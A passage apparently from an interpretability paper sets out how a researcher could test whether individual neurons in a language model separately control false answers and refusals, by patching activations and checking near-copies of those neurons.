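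The sets for single languages had between 27 and 915 neurons, far fewer than the sets for analogies but still many more than one. To support a special-unit claim in the same way, a researcher would need two individual neurons, for example K for false answers and R for refusals. Setting K to its value from a right answer should reduce false answers and change the refusal rate by no more than a stated margin. Setting R to its value from an answered question should reduce refusals and change the rate of false answers, among questions the model already answered, by no more than a similar margin. The researcher would then repeat both tests with near-copies of K and R, because if a near-copy produces the same pattern, the specialised function belongs to a group of neurons.
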